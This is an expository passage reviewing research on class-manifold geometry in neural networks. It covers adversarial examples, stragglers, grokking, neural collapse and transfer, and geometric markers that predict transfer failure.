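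Such a small change can flip the answer of a linear readout. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each weight is 1 or −1, and the weighted sum is 10, where a positive sum means yes. Lowering every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raising every pixel with a negative weight by 0.02 reduces the sum by 784 × 0.02 = 15.7, to −5.7, and the answer becomes no. If the same small changes had random signs, they would typically move the sum by only 0.02 × √784 = 0.56, so random noise almost never exposes a weakness that an attacker can easily exploit. The fast gradient sign method applies the same attack to a deep network, using the slope of the error in place of the weights.

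A wide gap between classes in the last layer doesn't prevent this, because the earlier layers can amplify a tiny change in the pixels into one large enough to cross the gap. Capacity and probe accuracy at a hidden layer don't measure this amplification.

One defence is to train on adversarial examples. Frosst and colleagues compared an MNIST network trained this way with an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network had higher entanglement in both convolutional layers (2.21 against 1.39 in the first, and 1.97 against 0.75 in the second) but much lower entanglement in the fully connected layer that followed (0.46 against 1.75). It therefore mixed the classes more at first and separated them more later. The comparison used a single batch of 128 images. Because the experiment varied the training examples and didn't directly vary entanglement, it can't show that entanglement made the network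 robust.

Frosst and colleagues found that attacks on their entangled networks were easier to detect, because an altered image had unusually few neighbours from the predicted class in the hidden layers. They don't claim that the networks resist attacks.

### Classes that move apart and then partly return

In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) tracked two classes throughout training. Their main network had 20 hidden units and learned to tell odd from even digits in 8,192 MNIST images. For the first 30 to 40 epochs, each class shrank and the two centres moved apart. Then both changes partly reversed, but the classes remained smaller and further apart than before training.

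At the turning point, the network still misclassified about 800 digits, which Ciceri and colleagues call stragglers. Two runs from different starting weights shared about 85% of them, compared with 9% for random sets of the same size. Stragglers tend to lie far from the centre of their own class and close to others. The network can classify them correctly only by reducing the separation between the other images somewhat.

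The researchers tested this explanation by removing the stragglers and training again. The reversal disappeared, whereas removing the same number of random digits had little effect. Without the stragglers, the classes ended up more compact and better separated, but errors on new digits increased much more than after random removal.

The stragglers also carry information about where the boundary should be, so this result doesn't prove that the compactness raised the error. When the test images contained enough random noise, removing stragglers reduced the error, perhaps because fine detail about the boundary matters less when noise blurs the images.

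The classes also don't become tangled again in the strict sense. The same reversal occurred in a network with a linear hidden layer, which can't make inseparable classes separable, so radius and distance can change without untangling. The evidence comes mostly from the first hidden layer of small, fully connected networks. In deeper networks, the layers near the output behaved differently.

### Delayed success on new examples

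Separation and accuracy can also improve at different times. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues tracked N_crit during grokking, when accuracy on new examples improves late. The representation was already improving well before test accuracy jumped. Between 20% and 80% of the total fall in N_crit on training examples came before the jump, as did 5% to 50% of the fall on test examples.

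*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives a related explanation, in which the variation within classes shrinks on a different timescale from the training error. Both explanations rely on observations of training, so neither shows that increasing separation earlier would end the delay.

Chou and colleagues did intervene in a different case, an earlier example of grokking on MNIST that used only 1,000 training images and multiplied the initial weights by more than four. During the delay before test accuracy jumped, probe accuracy fell and N_crit rose, so the representation was getting worse. When they used standard initial weights and more data, the delay disappeared. The unusual training setup had therefore caused it, and the late jump is not evidence that networks normally separate digits late.

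They found a similar cause for one case of double descent, in which test performance improves, worsens and then improves again. The training set contained wrong labels. N_crit rose while performance was getting worse, and the readout increasingly followed the wrong labels during the recovery. When they removed the wrong labels, the double descent and both warning signs disappeared.

### Why collapse can hurt transfer

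Separation can have a different effect when someone reuses a network for new classes. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. They froze the features and fitted linear readouts on eight other data sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the objectives. Softmax is the standard one.

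| Objective | ImageNet | Car models, frozen features | Car models, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 45.4 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Every objective that improved ImageNet accuracy also separated the ImageNet classes more in the last hidden layer. But on most of the new data sets, the frozen features from these objectives did worse than those from softmax. The Pets data set was a partial exception, where label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain, raised accuracy from 92.0% to 92.9%, perhaps because ImageNet already includes many dog breeds.

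Collapse can explain the losses. If a network maps every sports car to the same point, no readout can tell one model of sports car from another. Partial collapse can also lower accuracy. Suppose two car models differ by 1 unit along some feature, and unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold halfway between them is right 84% of the time. If training shrinks the difference to 0.1 and leaves the unrelated variation unchanged, accuracy drops to 54%. Shrinking both equally would be less harmful, since a readout could compensate with larger weights.

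Retraining the whole network removed most of the differences between objectives, as the last column shows. Consistent with this, Kornblith and colleagues also found that the objectives mainly changed the last third of the network. Earlier layers still carried the details that the last ones had discarded. A gap remained on a set of scenes, where cosine softmax reached only 56.9%, compared with 63.4% for softmax.

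Switching to these objectives is an intervention, but it also changes the scale of the outputs and how the network learns. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) targeted collapse more directly. They first compared the layers of a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more collapse transferred worse to new classes (a correlation of −0.60) but were better at flagging images from unfamiliar classes (0.77). These are correlations, and layers at different depths differ in many other ways.

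They then built networks with two parts. In the first part, the encoder, they discouraged collapse with the penalty

−average of ln(distance to the nearest other image in the batch).

This penalty grows without limit as images of a class converge on one point. The second part, a projector with fixed weights, encouraged collapse. Harun and colleagues used the encoder's features to learn new classes and the whole network to detect unfamiliar images, and this design did well at both tasks.

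Harun and colleagues' detection result seems to contradict that of Frosst and colleagues, who improved detection by mixing the classes in the hidden layers and looking for neighbours there. Harun and colleagues instead computed a score from the final outputs. A network could keep varied features in its hidden layers and still collapse the classes near its output.

*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that for a model to learn new classes from a few examples, variation within a class has to be small only along the directions that matter for the decision. Other directions can then keep information for other tasks.

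Ordinary training doesn't always produce strong collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of it within the usual training time on two image data sets and two text data sets. Full collapse therefore can't explain every failure to transfer.

### Training with and without labels

In *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, Kuoch, Chou and colleagues compared three training methods that use labels with seven that don't. All the networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They tested the networks on the same kind of images that Majaj and colleagues had used.

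In the later layers, networks trained with labels had higher capacity than label-free networks because their class manifolds had smaller radii and fewer dimensions. The label-free networks had larger manifolds, but their directions of variation were more similar across classes. DiCarlo and Cox had imagined this kind of alignment. It may be useful for reading pose or size, because a linear readout fitted to one object's variation tended to work better on another's when the two objects' manifolds were more aligned.

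Macaque IT was closer to the networks trained without labels in radius, dimension and capacity. Kuoch and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the brain learns by the same methods. The networks share an architecture, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because the training methods also differ in how they alter and compare images. The links between alignment and readout accuracy are correlations.

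### Predicting failure on new classes

If excessive compression harms transfer, we might be able to use the geometry of familiar classes to predict which networks will fail on new ones. Chou and colleagues tested this in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with different settings. All exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and got between 88% and 95% on the test images, but linear probes on their features differed widely in how well they classified the new classes of CIFAR-100.

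Two GLUE measures of the CIFAR-10 manifolds, effective dimension and utility, predicted these differences much better than CIFAR-10 accuracy did. Networks with lower values generally did worse on the new classes. A low effective dimension suggests that a network relies on few features, and utility approaches 0 when classes shrink to points.

The researchers then applied the two markers to 20 publicly available architectures, each with an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights. The newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet. In one small RegNet, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 78.8% but lowered effective dimension from 11.3 to 9.4 and accuracy on car models from 52.9% to 43.4%.

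For 14 of the architectures, the markers clearly predicted which set of weights would transfer better. Across nine new data sets, these predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

The markers have a smaller lead over another simple rule, always choosing the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The markers pointed to the older weights in 13 of the 14 architectures, and their extra successes all came from the other one, a WideResNet, where they correctly pointed to the newer weights. They predicted poorly on the two largest vision transformers, with 1 and 4 correct predictions out of 9 each.

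Chou and colleagues compared existing networks without directly changing dimension or utility, so their results don't show that raising either would improve transfer. High dimension isn't enough by itself, since untrained networks also have it and generalise poorly. The markers also didn't carry over to familiar classes in corrupted images, such as noisy or pixellated ones, where accuracy on ordinary test images was the best predictor.
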